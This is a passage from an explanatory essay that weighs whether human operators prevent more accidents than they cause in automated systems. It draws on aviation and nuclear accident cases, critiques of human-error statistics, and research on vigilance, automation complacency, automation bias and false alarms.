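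Later that year, a commission appointed by President Carter and chaired by the mathematician John Kemeny concluded that the accident would have been a relatively insignificant incident if the operators had kept the emergency cooling on through the early stages. The staff would still have had to find the leak and close a backup valve, but they would have had much more time. Of the accidents described here, this one gives the best evidence against operators, because the machine had already started the right response and they stopped it.

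Over Überlingen in southern Germany, a crew ignored advice from an automated system. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev passenger jet and a DHL Boeing 757 freighter were on crossing courses at 36,000 feet. A controller in Zurich noticed this very late. Both aircraft carried TCAS, a collision-avoidance system that detects nearby aircraft and, when two are about to collide, tells one crew to climb and the other to descend.

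Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accident Investigation reconstructed the last minute before the collision in its 2004 report. With 43 seconds left, the controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seven seconds later TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, instructed the Tupolev's crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The controller could not see these instructions, and he repeated his own. The Tupolev's crew obeyed him and the DHL crew obeyed TCAS, so both aircraft descended. They collided at about 34,900 feet, and all 71 people aboard died.

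The two aircraft would have missed each other if the Tupolev had climbed. They would probably have missed even if its crew had ignored both instructions and stayed level, because the DHL freighter had descended about 1,100 feet by the time of the collision. The margin would have been somewhat smaller than that, since TCAS instructed the DHL crew to descend faster once the Tupolev was also descending. If the controller's radio had failed, TCAS would very likely have kept the aircraft apart.

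But the usual roles were reversed at Überlingen. People were responsible for keeping the aircraft apart, and TCAS was the backup for their errors. The controller had already erred by not noticing the conflict minutes earlier. The accident therefore shows that people can defeat a good automatic fallback, which is slightly different from being a bad fallback themselves.

### Germanwings 9525: deliberate harm

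On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings Airbus A320 was cruising at 38,000 feet between Barcelona and Düsseldorf when the captain left the cockpit. Within about a minute, the co-pilot had changed the autopilot's altitude setting to 100 feet, and the aircraft began to descend. The captain asked to be let back in, then tried to break down the door, which the industry had strengthened against hijackers after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Controllers called repeatedly and got no answer. About ten minutes after the descent began, the aircraft hit a mountainside in the French Alps, killing all 150 people aboard.

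The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, concluded in 2016 that the co-pilot of Germanwings Flight 9525 had deliberately crashed the aircraft while the captain was out of the cockpit. He had briefly set the selected altitude to 100 feet several times on the outbound flight that morning, also while the captain was out.

If the co-pilot had done nothing, the autopilot would have held 38,000 feet until the captain came back. Nothing was wrong with the aircraft, and the automation followed its instructions accurately to the end. Such cases are rare, but investigators reached a similar conclusion about a Mozambican airliner whose captain locked out his co-pilot in November 2013. These cases matter for the argument because practice and skill, which help against every other kind of error, don't prevent a pilot from crashing on purpose.

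### Air India 171: no finding yet

Nobody can yet say whether a human operator caused the crash of Air India 171. The Boeing 787 crashed just after taking off from Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 260 people, 19 of them on the ground. The latest official report is still the *Preliminary Report* (2025) from India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau. About three seconds after lift-off, according to the summary in Hindustan Times' *Why did AI 171's fuel switches move to cutoff?* (2026), the two engine fuel switches moved from "run" to "cutoff", one second apart. Both engines had been running normally until then. On the cockpit recording, one pilot asks the other why he cut off the fuel, and the other replies that he did not. The switches went back to "run" within 10 to 14 seconds and the engines began to relight, but there was not enough time or height to recover.

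The bureau did not establish why the switches moved or which pilot said what. India's Ministry of Civil Aviation (2025) said that the preliminary report "does not contain any conclusion". The newspaper went further than the investigators by suggesting that the cut-off may have been unintentional.

In 2018 the US regulator issued an advisory bulletin about fuel switches whose locks might not engage, according to the Hindustan Times. In July 2026 the Indian government said that investigators had found nothing abnormal in the locking mechanism on this aircraft and were examining the thrust control module, according to IANS's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane* (2026). On 18 November the government's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the investigation was almost finished, NDTV Profit reported in *Air India Crash Probe Nears End, Centre Tells Supreme Court* (2026). No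 date had been set for the final report when Eastern Eye published *Pilots' body says Air India crash jet suffered electrical failure in 2022* (2026).

If a pilot moved the switches, accidentally or deliberately, the pilot caused the accident. If a fault in the aircraft moved them, returning them to "run" was part of an attempt to save the aircraft that failed because there was too little time.

### When the designer's error reaches the accident through the operator

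Defenders of operators reply that many of these errors began with somebody else. Reason himself made this point by distinguishing active failures, which people at the controls commit and which take effect almost at once, from latent failures, which designers, managers and regulators may have left in the system years before. On this view, operators inherit flaws in the system and happen to trigger them.

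The errors at Three Mile Island are unlikely to have been the fault of one careless crew, because trained operators at another plant had misread the same situation in the same way. A light in the control room went out when the system signaled the relief valve to close, so the operators wrongly believed it had shut. No instrument directly measured the water level over the core, and more than a hundred alarms went off in the first few minutes. The operators cut back the emergency cooling, as operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had a reactor from the same manufacturer, had done for the same reason in 1977. Engineers at the manufacturer had asked for clearer instructions after the Davis-Besse incident, but these never reached Three Mile Island.

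It also fits Überlingen, although there the rules and working arrangements led people into error. TCAS gave the Tupolev's crew a clear instruction, but the German investigators found that the international rules and operating manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory about what to do when TCAS and a controller disagreed. In Zurich, one controller was doing the work of two while his colleague rested, a practice that management tolerated at night. Technicians had also taken part of the conflict-warning system and the main telephone lines out of service for maintenance. Regulators later stated explicitly that crews must follow TCAS, and some newer autopilots can do so automatically.

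Both the automation and the crew contributed to the crash of Asiana 214. The NTSB named the complexity of the autothrottle and autopilot as a contributing factor, and found that Boeing's documentation and the airline's training had described them inadequately. An American test pilot and European regulators had already questioned the same autothrottle behaviour when assessing the Boeing 787. But the pilots' displays showed the falling speed, and the thrust levers were visibly at idle. The board's acting chairman, Christopher Hart, said the crew relied too much on systems whose interactions they did not fully understand (Military and Aerospace Electronics, *NTSB*, 2014), a criticism that also applies to the people who trained them.

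Misleading feedback helps to explain why the crew of Air France 447 never recovered once the aircraft was deep in the stall. The computers treated angle-of-attack readings as invalid when the measured speed was below 60 knots, so the stall warning stopped as the situation got worse. When the co-pilot lowered the nose a little, the speed rose, the readings became valid and the warning started again, as if he had done something wrong. The flight director, a pair of guidance bars on the main display, had also reappeared at times and pointed towards a nose-up input. Misleading feedback is a weaker explanation of how the crew got into the stall, because the warning worked correctly for 54 seconds at that stage. Their lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude with unreliable airspeed explains more of that.

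The reply does not explain TransAsia 235 well. A faulty component started the sequence, but the cockpit display correctly identified engine two as the failed engine, a procedure existed, and the other pilot asked for a check. The latent failures were in the company. Gulf Times reports that the pilot had shown "continued difficulties" with emergencies in training and was still allowed to fly, and AIN adds that the airline's management and Taiwan's regulator were at fault. A clearer display would not have fixed these serious failings.

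In the 1989 Kegworth accident in England, which killed 47 people, the crew of a British Midland Boeing 737 shut down the wrong engine. The instruments that showed which engine was vibrating were small and hard to read. When the pilots throttled back the good engine, the vibration and the smell of smoke happened to lessen, which seemed to confirm their diagnosis.

The co-pilot of Germanwings 9525 crashed the plane deliberately, and no display or mode misled anyone. The cockpit door kept the captain out because engineers had built it to resist forced entry. The BEA focused on medical supervision rather than the door's design. Doctors had treated the co-pilot for psychiatric symptoms, but no one told the aviation authorities or the airline. A better reporting system might have stopped him from flying.

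Where the reply is right, it changes who should answer for the accident and what engineers should fix, but the accident still counts toward *e*. The core at Three Mile Island would have stayed covered if the operators had left the pumps alone, whoever was responsible for the misleading light. The reply does show that *e* depends on the display, training and rules as well as the person, so a company can lower it without finding better people.

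As Bainbridge pointed out, designers make errors too, and removing the operator would eliminate only one of the ways those errors cause accidents. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, for instance, software acting on one faulty sensor repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

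## Do people prevent more accidents than they cause?

Case studies show that people both rescue failing systems and cause accidents in working ones, but not which they do more often, so both sides of the argument turn to statistics. People who want to replace operators cite the share of accidents that involve human error, usually 70 to 80 per cent in aviation and 94 per cent on the road. Defenders of pilots can cite a NASA calculation that pilots intervene about 157,000 times for every accident involving human error. None of these figures measures either of the quantities needed for a fair comparison, which in the formula *f* × (1 − *r*) + *e* are the rescues, *f* × *r*, and the introduced accidents, *e*.

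### The 70 to 80 per cent of aviation accidents

NASA's researchers and others take the aviation figure from Douglas Wiegmann and Scott Shappell. In *A Human Error Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2001), Wiegmann and Shappell wrote that human error is "implicated" in 70 to 80 per cent of civil and military aviation accidents, citing three earlier publications, one of them their own. Their 2001 study could not have produced this figure. It covered 119 accidents to scheduled US flights between 1990 and 1996 and included only accidents that investigators had attributed at least partly to the crew, so human error was implicated in all of them.

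The study was meant to test the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), a way of sorting errors that its researchers had first developed for the US Navy and Marine Corps. HFACS builds on Reason's distinction between active and latent failures and has four levels: the crew's unsafe acts, the conditions that made those acts more likely, poor supervision, and the influence of the organisation. Suppose a tired captain forgets to set the flaps, the co-pilot notices but says nothing, and their supervisor had scheduled too little rest. Forgetting the flaps is an unsafe act, the tiredness and the silence are conditions, and the schedule is a failure of supervision. One accident can count in several categories, so the percentages add up to more than 100.

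A psychologist and a pilot separately sorted the 319 causes the NTSB had identified in the 119 accidents. They agreed fairly well, scoring 0.71 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement. About 60 per cent of the accidents involved a slip or lapse in a practised skill, 29 per cent a poor decision and 27 per cent a violation. Only 16 per cent involved supervision or the organisation. Wiegmann and Shappell suggested that supervisory and organisational factors might matter less than Reason's model implied, or that investigators might rarely identify them. They could not tell which, because the coders sorted only causes the NTSB had already named, and agreement between the coders does not show that the NTSB's list was complete.

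This procedure does not test whether the accident would have happened without the error. Investigators would implicate a co-pilot who flies a sound aircraft into a mountain, an accident that would not have happened without him. They would also implicate a crew that loses both engines in a hailstorm and then misjudges the glide, although that aircraft would have crashed anyway with nobody at the controls. The first accident belongs in *e*, while the second is a failed rescue. Because the 70 to 80 per cent includes both kinds, *e* is probably smaller than the number of accidents involving human error, but nobody knows by how much. "Human error" can also include mistakes by mechanics or controllers, which removing the pilots would not prevent.

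Human error's share of accidents can rise even if people make no more errors. Wiegmann and Shappell compare accidents due *solely* to mechanical failure with accidents due *at least in part* to human error, so any accident with both causes counts as human error. They report that mechanical accidents had fallen markedly over 40 years and human-error accidents much more slowly. Imagine 100 accidents, 50 purely mechanical and 50 involving human error. If engineers prevent 35 of the mechanical ones, human error's share rises from 50 to 77 per cent (50 of the remaining 65). The high share is a good reason to work on human error next, but it doesn't show that flying would be safer without people.

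### The 94 per cent of road crashes

The road figure comes from *Critical Reasons for Crashes* (2015), a brief summary by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Between 2005 and 2007 its investigators collected information at the scene of 5,470 crashes, a sample weighted to represent about 2.2 million crashes nationwide. They assigned each crash a "critical reason" and attributed it to a driver in 94 per cent of cases.

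A critical reason is the immediate reason for the event that led to the crash, and often the last failure in a chain. If a driver takes a badly marked bend too fast on worn tyres, the last failure is the driver's speed, even if better markings or tyres would have prevented the crash. Streetsblog's *The 94% Error* (2020) pointed out NHTSA's warning that the critical reason was "not intended to be interpreted as the cause of the crash", or as a finding of fault. Many people still read it that way. For example, the headline of the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Survey* (2019) was "Survey: Driver at fault in 94% of crashes".

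Similar figures had circulated for decades. Visual Expert, a website on human factors, traces one of 92.6 per cent to a 1979 study. Stanford CIS (2013), an internet law centre, lists a British figure of 95 per cent from 1980, which included pedestrians' errors and impairment. It also lists an American figure of 99 per cent from 2001, for crashes that a driver's behaviour "caused or contributed to". NHTSA officials used to quote 93 per cent, which does not appear in the 2008 survey report that was probably its source. The figures rest on different definitions, so their similarity does not mean that they independently confirm one another.

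The 94 per cent figure has two further limits as evidence about human fallbacks. Drivers in the survey were driving their cars, not standing by for automation to fail, so they had the opportunity to make the last error in almost every crash. The survey also sampled only crashes, so it left out the times a driver braked for a child or made room for somebody else's mistake. The figure could be 94 per cent whether drivers avoided 9 hazards out of 10 or 99 out of 100.

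### NASA's thought experiment

Jon Holbrook, a NASA researcher, objected to the conclusions people draw from error statistics. One of his examples was a 2016 Uber document on flying taxis, which treated full autonomy as the quickest way to the safest operation. In *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), he combined three published figures to show what this reasoning omits.

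Boeing counted 388 accidents in 244 million jet departures worldwide between 2007 and 2016. Holbrook took 80 per cent as the share of accidents involving human error, which gives 310. For the flights without an accident, he used the PARC/CAST working group's 2013 figure that malfunctions occur on 20 per cent of normal flights, and assumed that pilots intervened on each of those. That gives 48.8 million flights on which pilots intervened and no accident occurred.

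| | Flights without an accident | Accidents |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed to human intervention | 48,799,922 | 310 |
| Not attributed to human intervention | 195,199,690 | 78 |
| Total | 243,999,612 | 388 |

Dividing 48.8 million by 310 gives about 157,000 interventions for each accident involving human error. Multiplying the number of safe flights per accident, about 629,000, by 20 per cent and dividing by 80 per cent gives the same answer. The ratio is therefore large mostly because accidents are rare. If better engines halved the number of accidents and human error's share stayed at 80 per cent, the ratio would double even if pilots did nothing differently.

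The table's columns use "human intervention" to mean different things, managing a malfunction in one and making an error in the other, so the 157,000 can't be used as evidence in the pilots' favour. The table also doesn't show that human involvement makes accidents more likely. One in 157,000 flights in the top row ended in an accident, compared with one in 2.5 million in the row below, a rate 16 times as high. But the mismatch between the columns undermines this comparison too, and pilots intervene when something has already gone wrong.

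Holbrook called this a thought experiment, and it supports his modest conclusion that error statistics ignore nearly everything pilots do. *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article by NASA researchers in a pilots' union magazine, goes further by presenting the ratio as the number of times pilots "intervened to keep flights safe" and concluding that "pilots cause safety every day".

The 20 per cent figure cannot support that wording. It comes from Line Operations Safety Audits (LOSA), in which trained observers watched 9,155 ordinary flights at airlines that had asked for an audit. They recorded malfunctions as "threats", which PARC/CAST defines as things that can make a flight more complex and potentially reduce its safety margins. Equipment that the airline already knew was out of order and could legally fly without also counts if it affected the operation. The working group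 credited pilots with managing these malfunctions, but it did not conclude that each of those flights would otherwise have been unsafe.

The ratio also includes every malfunction that a crew dealt with, however trivial, but only those errors made on flights that ended in an accident. Most errors are harmless too. In the LOSA data, 63 per cent of errors in using the automation had no consequences, and crews detected and acted on 52 per cent before those errors were linked to a further error or an unsafe state of the aircraft. 87 per cent of unstable approaches, such as those that were too fast or too high, still ended in a landing within all limits. Counting every harmless error would make the ratio far smaller. It makes more sense to count only the malfunctions that would otherwise have become accidents.

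### How many malfunctions would have become accidents?

Let *q* be the share of managed malfunctions that would have ended in an accident if the crew had not acted. Crews then prevented 48.8 million × *q* accidents. That number equals the 310 accidents involving human error when *q* is 310 ÷ 48.8 million, or about 1 in 157,000.

| Value of *q* | Rescues in ten years | Accidents involving human error |
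|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 4,880 | 310 |
| 1 in 157,000 | 310 | 310 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 49 | 310 |

Nobody has measured *q*. About 1,800 of the 9,155 audited flights had a malfunction. If *q* were at the break-even value, observers would have to watch nearly 800,000 flights to expect one malfunction that would have caused an accident without the crew, and they would then have to judge correctly what would have happened. Incident reports are not much help because pilots choose whether to file them, so the number of reports doesn't show how often something happens. PARC/CAST also found no simple relationship between how many incidents of a certain type occur and how many accidents follow (Finding 28).

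For today's airliners, *q* is probably above the break-even value. The 310 accidents amount to 31 a year, so pilots prevent more accidents than they cause if more than 31 jet malfunctions a year worldwide would have ended in an accident without them. That seems likely, because a fault can disconnect the autopilot and leave the crew to fly the aircraft, as on Qantas 72. The calculation also leaves out accidents that pilots prevent when nothing on the aircraft has failed, such as those that bad weather or a controller's mistake would have caused. Some of the 310 were presumably accidents that pilots tried but failed to prevent, rather than ones they caused.

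But this answer partly reflects how designers divide the work. They leave pilots the failures that the automation cannot handle, and as one would expect, those failures would be fatal without pilots. A machine designed to replace the crew would have its own rates of rescue and error. Suppose *q* is 1 in 10,000, so that pilots made 4,880 rescues. A machine that recovered 97 per cent of those flights would lose 146. If it also avoided all 310 accidents involving human error, a generous assumption, it would be safer than the pilots as long as it introduced fewer than 164 accidents of its own. A machine that recovered only 90 per cent would lose 488 flights and be less safe than the pilots even if it introduced no accidents. So even if people prevent many times more accidents than they cause, a machine could be either safer or less safe than they are.

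### Recording what goes right

Better data on rescues would narrow the range of possible answers. PARC/CAST reported the shortage of such data in its Finding 25. The working group could find only one source, LOSA, that deliberately recorded positive behaviour on normal flights. Many major incidents were rescues, but investigators rarely described in detail what the crew had done well.

Even trained observers find success hard to describe. The working group studied the notes LOSA observers wrote about crews whose use of automation they had rated outstanding. Nearly 40 per cent of the notes on the period before take-off had too little information to explain the rating. Few of the rest described more than sound compliance with required procedures. This worried the working group because it suggested that many crews did less.

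The Danish safety researcher Erik Hollnagel distinguishes two approaches to safety. Safety-I means analysing accidents and incidents to prevent what can go wrong, and Safety-II means studying everyday work to support what goes well. Holbrook wants aviation to use both, and explains the difference with a map on which many paths lead away from danger but not all of them lead to safety.

Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, argue that everyday work always differs from the work that designers and managers imagine, and that people fill the gap by adapting. They cite a study of anaesthetists who monitored heart patients with a new computer system. To follow rapid changes in blood pressure, the staff developed an elaborate routine for rearranging the display before each operation, and came to call the result the "normal" screen. An accident database would not record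 this routine, because nothing went wrong.

Hollnagel and Dekker conclude that no system could function without such variability. The anaesthetists are a good example, but variability also includes the TransAsia pilot who skipped the check that would have identified the failed engine. If researchers call a departure from procedure "adaptation" when it ends well and "violation" when it ends badly, they can't learn whether departures make people safer. Holbrook recognised this problem in existing classifications of good performance, which included actions such as abandoning a take-off, which may be wise or unnecessary depending on the circumstances. He looked instead for behaviour that would be desirable whatever the outcome, such as anticipating that a procedure won't work or checking how busy a colleague is.

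His team found examples by interviewing pilots and controllers, then searched recorded flight data for them. One test used 1,000 flights, half of which were too fast at 1,000 feet. An algorithm identified which states of the aircraft tended to precede the excess speed. The researchers then looked for flights that had the same warning signs but were at a normal speed at 1,000 feet. On one of these, the pilot had traded height for speed earlier, which left room to slow down by adding drag. This comes close to detecting a pilot preventing a small problem that nobody would have reported, although Holbrook said that more context was needed to understand such differences.

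Other researchers have continued this work. The *ISAP 2021 Proceedings*, from an aviation psychology symposium, include a study of how people describe safety-producing behaviour in voluntary incident reports. Sarter and colleagues published their study of 14 rescues in 2023. In 2024 NASA was developing ways to find patterns across several kinds of airline safety data, and still described pilots' routine contribution to safety as "largely unstudied". These projects can show how people succeed. To estimate *q*, researchers would also have to work out what would have happened if the people had done nothing, perhaps by replaying recorded malfunctions in a simulator without a crew's response.

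### Hindsight and blame

Counts of human error depend on what investigators regard as an error, and investigators make that judgment knowing the outcome. In experiments published in 1975, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people accounts of historical events. Those who were told an outcome judged it to have been more likely than those who were not, and were largely unaware that the knowledge had influenced them. An investigator who knows that the relief valve at Three Mile Island was stuck open can easily see which of a hundred alarms mattered, but the operators had to work that out while all of them were sounding.

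Sidney Dekker, a safety researcher who has also flown airliners, argues in *The Field Guide to Understanding Human Error* that "human error" is a label people attach afterwards, not a cause. Calling an action an error means the operator should have done something else, but doesn't explain why the action seemed sensible at the time. Dekker therefore thinks an investigation should start with finding an error rather than end there. This is good advice for preventing the next accident, but it matters less for estimating *e*, which does not depend on whether the action was reasonable.

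In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator may bear the moral and legal responsibility despite having had only limited control. She compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which crushes in a collision to protect the people inside, because blaming the operator protects the technology and its makers. Her examples include Three Mile Island and Air France 447.

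Some evidence from inside the industry supports her. Manufacturers told PARC/CAST that worries about product liability sometimes discouraged them from sharing data on weaknesses in their designs. Companies sometimes held back improvements because a change could look like an admission that the product was defective. The working group also found that people mostly categorised events as "pilot error" or "controller error", and that investigators collected very little information about company policies, economic pressure or the complexity of the equipment (Finding 27). Designers' and managers' errors are therefore probably undercounted compared with operators' errors.

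Investigators have good reasons to keep recording what operators did wrong. Wiegmann and Shappell write that when a part breaks, laboratory tests show why, the result goes into a well-organised database, and engineers use it to develop a specific remedy. Information about a pilot's mistake is usually vague, so safety programmes follow intuition or fashion and achieve less. A precise record can also show that a remedy isn't working. In their sample, the share of accidents involving poor crew coordination stayed roughly constant for seven years, despite heavy investment in training to improve it.

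Specific descriptions of errors are more useful than broad categories. The PARC/CAST working group found "manual handling error" in over 60 per cent of the accidents it reviewed. It learned little from that category until it looked at what the pilots had done, such as recovering incorrectly from an unusual attitude, which airlines can train pilots to avoid. In 1996 an FAA team recommended that investigators who suspect human error also thoroughly examine the design, training and procedures behind it. In 2013 the working group still had difficulty finding investigations that looked in depth at errors other than those made on the front line.

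## Why do people who watch reliable automation miss its failures?

A person can only rescue a system if they notice that it is failing. Someone who notices 60 per cent of dangerous failures can recover at most 60 per cent of them, which limits *r* in the formula *f* × (1 − *r*) + *e*. Many of the failures that people miss are in plain view. The displays in front of the crew of Asiana 214 showed the airspeed falling. Psychologists have studied such misses since the 1940s and found several causes, and a remedy for one may not work for another.

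### Mackworth's clock

During the Second World War, British airmen searched the Bay of Biscay for German submarines by watching radar screens for small blips. They were well trained and had every reason to concentrate, but they missed more blips the longer they had been on watch. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He had people watch a pointer move around a blank clock face in equal steps and report the occasional double step. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter in a review of research relevant to tank crews, their accuracy fell by about 10 per cent after half an hour, then more slowly for the rest of the two-hour session. Many later experiments have found this decline, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. It is usually complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it happens in the first 15.

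During a long watch, people often miss signals because they want more evidence before reporting one, rather than because they are tired and have stopped seeing them. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people decide whether they have seen something, separates these two reasons for a miss. Suppose the operator of the imaginary water tank is watching a flickering gauge and has to report any real drop. If the operator can no longer tell a drop from a flicker, their sensitivity has fallen. If they can still tell but now want more evidence before reporting it, their criterion has become stricter. A stricter criterion produces more misses and fewer false reports, and both usually happen during a long watch. In many experiments, sensitivity hardly changes. It seems to fall mainly when the signals are hard to distinguish, events come quickly or the task puts a load on memory.

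People may adopt the stricter criterion because they learn how rare the signals are. If so, part of the decrement is a sensible adjustment, and better automation would make the problem worse. Other findings in the chapter are consistent with this. People detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rare, and those who practised with frequent signals later do better than those who practised with rare ones, whichever rate they are tested at. Operators whose automation has run without trouble for years have, in effect, been practising with rare signals all that time.

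Mackworth's task is a poor model of a cockpit or control room in that his participants had only one thing to watch. Experiments with more complicated displays have had conflicting results. When Jerison gave people three displays, performance began to decline from the first signal. Adams and colleagues used between 6 and 36 sources of signals and found little or no decline over several hours, although people missed many signals throughout. The vigilance decrement is therefore well established for dull, simple watching, but it can't fully explain why pilots miss failures, since they have several things to do and sometimes miss a failure that happens early in a flight.

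### Automation complacency: attention goes elsewhere

People with several tasks tend to neglect the one that the automation is handling. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published the best-known experiment on this in 1993. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance*, a 1992 report for the US Navy by Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, describes an experiment with the same design.

Twenty-four adults worked on a simple flight simulation. They manually kept a target centred with a joystick and moved fuel between tanks. A computer routine monitored four gauges and was meant to correct any gauge whose pointer drifted off centre. These malfunctions occurred 16 times every ten minutes, and the routine missed some of them. When it missed one, the participant had 10 seconds to notice the pointer and press a key. The experimenters told the participants that the routine was not completely reliable and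 that they had to supervise it.

For half of the participants, the routine's reliability never changed. It caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block for some of them, and 9 of the 16 for the others. For the other half, its reliability alternated between these two levels from block to block. The variable-reliability group soon detected more than 80 per cent of the malfunctions the routine had missed, while the constant-reliability group continued to do badly. The averages usually quoted from the published experiment are 82 per cent for the variable group and 33 per cent for the constant group. In the last 20 minutes the experimenters turned the routine off. The constant-reliability group then improved, but still did not catch up.

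People whose constant routine missed 7 of 16 malfunctions were no better at catching malfunctions than people whose constant routine missed 2. This suggests that people stop checking automation because it behaves consistently, not only because it is usually right. Parasuraman and colleagues expected this because the psychologist Ellen Langer had argued that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it and don't revise that view if the device keeps behaving as before.

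When monitoring the gauges was their only task, people detected nearly all the failures, whether or not reliability varied. The misses therefore came from competition between tasks. The engineering psychologist Neville Moray and others objected that such misses may not be complacency. Somebody with three tasks has to look away from each of them at times, and will miss some failures even if they divide their attention perfectly. To show complacency, a researcher would have to show that people checked less often than they should have. The experiment provides some evidence that they did. The variable-reliability group caught far more failures without doing measurably worse at tracking or fuel management, so the other group apparently could have checked more often without doing much worse at those tasks.

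The experiment probably doesn't give a realistic miss rate for working pilots or plant operators. Its automation missed between two and seven malfunctions every ten minutes, whereas a pilot may go for months without the automation missing an important one. Parasuraman and colleagues expected complacency to remain a problem even when automation was 99 to 100 per cent reliable, but they did not test this.

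### Automation bias: following the machine

Automation bias means relying on an automated system's advice, or on the absence of a warning, over other available evidence. Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues studied it for NASA in the 1990s and divided the resulting errors into two kinds. People make omission errors when they miss a problem because the automation did not report it, and commission errors when they follow its recommendation despite contradicting evidence.

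Skitka's report on the project, *Automation*, compared 80 students who did the same simulated flying tasks with or without an automated aid. The aid announced events and gave instructions. Out of 100 events, it failed to announce 6 and gave a wrong instruction on another 6. The experimenters told the students with the aid that it could make mistakes but that the gauges and the map were always right.

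The students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the 6 unannounced events. Those without it, who received no announcements at all, missed an average of 0.18 of the same 6. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the 6 wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter followed all 6. On average they estimated that the aid was right about 82 per cent of the time, below the true figure of 94 per cent, so they were not especially trusting. Those who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for a task made more errors of both kinds.

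But the aided students still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses out of 100 compared with 83.7 for the unaided students. They gave about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events where the aid was right, and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it was wrong. Such an aid would do more harm than good if a mistake on one of the 12 events did more than about 1.8 times as much damage as a mistake on one of the 88. In aviation the ratio could easily be higher, since missing a routine radio call matters much less than shutting down a working engine.

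Professionals make these errors too. In a simulator study that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 1998, airline pilots missed about half of the events that the automation failed to report. Almost all also shut down an engine after a false fire message, even though the engine's instruments looked normal. Afterwards, many remembered seeing other signs of fire that had not been there. This error is hard to study through interviews, because people may sincerely say that they checked.

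People make commission errors for different reasons. In later experiments, some people followed wrong advice after checking too few of the readings. Others checked the right reading but gave it too little weight, or looked directly at it without taking it in. Better access to the evidence would help only the people who had checked too few readings.

### Two names for one problem?

Parasuraman and the psychologist Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research on complacency and automation bias, which had developed separately, in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). Complacency concerns how often people check the automation, and it appears when other tasks compete for their attention. Automation bias concerns what people decide when they have a decision aid, and it can lead to commission errors as well as omissions. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the two overlap and that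 attention is central to both. An operator who misses a failure because the automation gave no warning could reasonably be described as either complacent or biased.

The review found complacency and automation bias in experts as well as novices. Simple practice did not overcome complacency, and neither instructions nor training prevented automation bias, though training can reduce some of the errors. Skitka tested 144 more students, some alone and some in pairs, and told one group specifically about omission and commission errors. That group followed an average of 2.59 of the 6 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for students who had the usual training. Requiring students to verify every instruction made no reliable difference, nor did showing the word "Verify" on the display or having a second student present.

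None of these measures reduced omission errors, probably because nothing prompts people to check when the automation is silent, whereas a wrong instruction gives them something to check. To avoid omission errors, a student would have had to check all the gauges constantly, which is the work the aid was supposed to save. The students were also beginners working in short sessions, so the results are weak evidence of what a long professional training programme could achieve.

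### Out of the loop: looking without understanding

Someone can look at the right display at the right time and still not realise that anything is wrong. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris studied this in 1995 using a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts, could help with the decisions or make them. The participants' control ranged from making every decision themselves to watching the system make them all. Then the system failed and they had to decide without it.

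People who had been watching the automation took longer to decide after it failed, and they had lower situation awareness. They could perceive the information just as well, but they understood less of what it meant. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was the change from active to passive processing. Participants who kept some control over the decisions lost less situation awareness.

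The controller on the leaking tank hides the leak by opening the inlet further. An operator who adjusts the inlet by hand every day knows that it is normally 40 per cent open, and will be suspicious at 80 per cent. Someone who has only watched the controller do it may read "80 per cent" correctly without realising that it is unusual. Paying closer attention would not help this second operator much.

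The effect of automation also depends on which part of the work it takes over. Endsley and David Kaber compared several divisions of labour in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999). While the automation worked, people benefited most from having the computer carry out the actions, but when it failed, they recovered less well than people who had been carrying out the actions themselves. Automation doesn't always reduce situation awareness, since people had better situation awareness when the computer chose between the options, perhaps because having fewer decisions to make gave them more time to follow what was going on.

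### Why alarms do not solve the problem

Automatic alarms help because people are bad at watching for rare failures. But when failures are very rare, most alarms will be false, even if the alarm system is accurate.

Suppose a fault occurs in 1 hour of every 10,000. The alarm catches 99 per cent of faults, but it also sounds in 1 per cent of normal hours. A million hours of operation would produce these results:

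| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours with a fault | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Normal hours | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are real, or about 1 in 100. An operator who works 2,000 hours a year would hear about 20 alarms a year, but a real one only about every five years. Most alarms are false because the large number of normal hours creates many more chances for a false alarm than for a real one.

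Engineers can make the alarm less sensitive, but then it misses more faults. If false alarms fell to 0.1 per cent of normal hours and the alarm caught only 90 per cent of faults, it would produce about 1,000 false alarms and 90 real ones. About 1 alarm in 12 would be real, which is much better, but the alarm would miss ten faults instead of one.

When false alarms are frequent, people usually ignore some alarms or answer them more slowly, which researchers call the cry-wolf effect. In an experiment by Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), most participants answered about the same share of alarms as were true. Someone who did this with the alarm in the table would ignore nearly all of its true warnings. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals in the United States, reported in 2013 that between 85 and 99 per cent of hospital alarm signals needed no action from staff. It had received reports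 of 98 alarm-related incidents over three and a half years, 80 of them fatal. Common causes included staff becoming used to alarms or turning them down.

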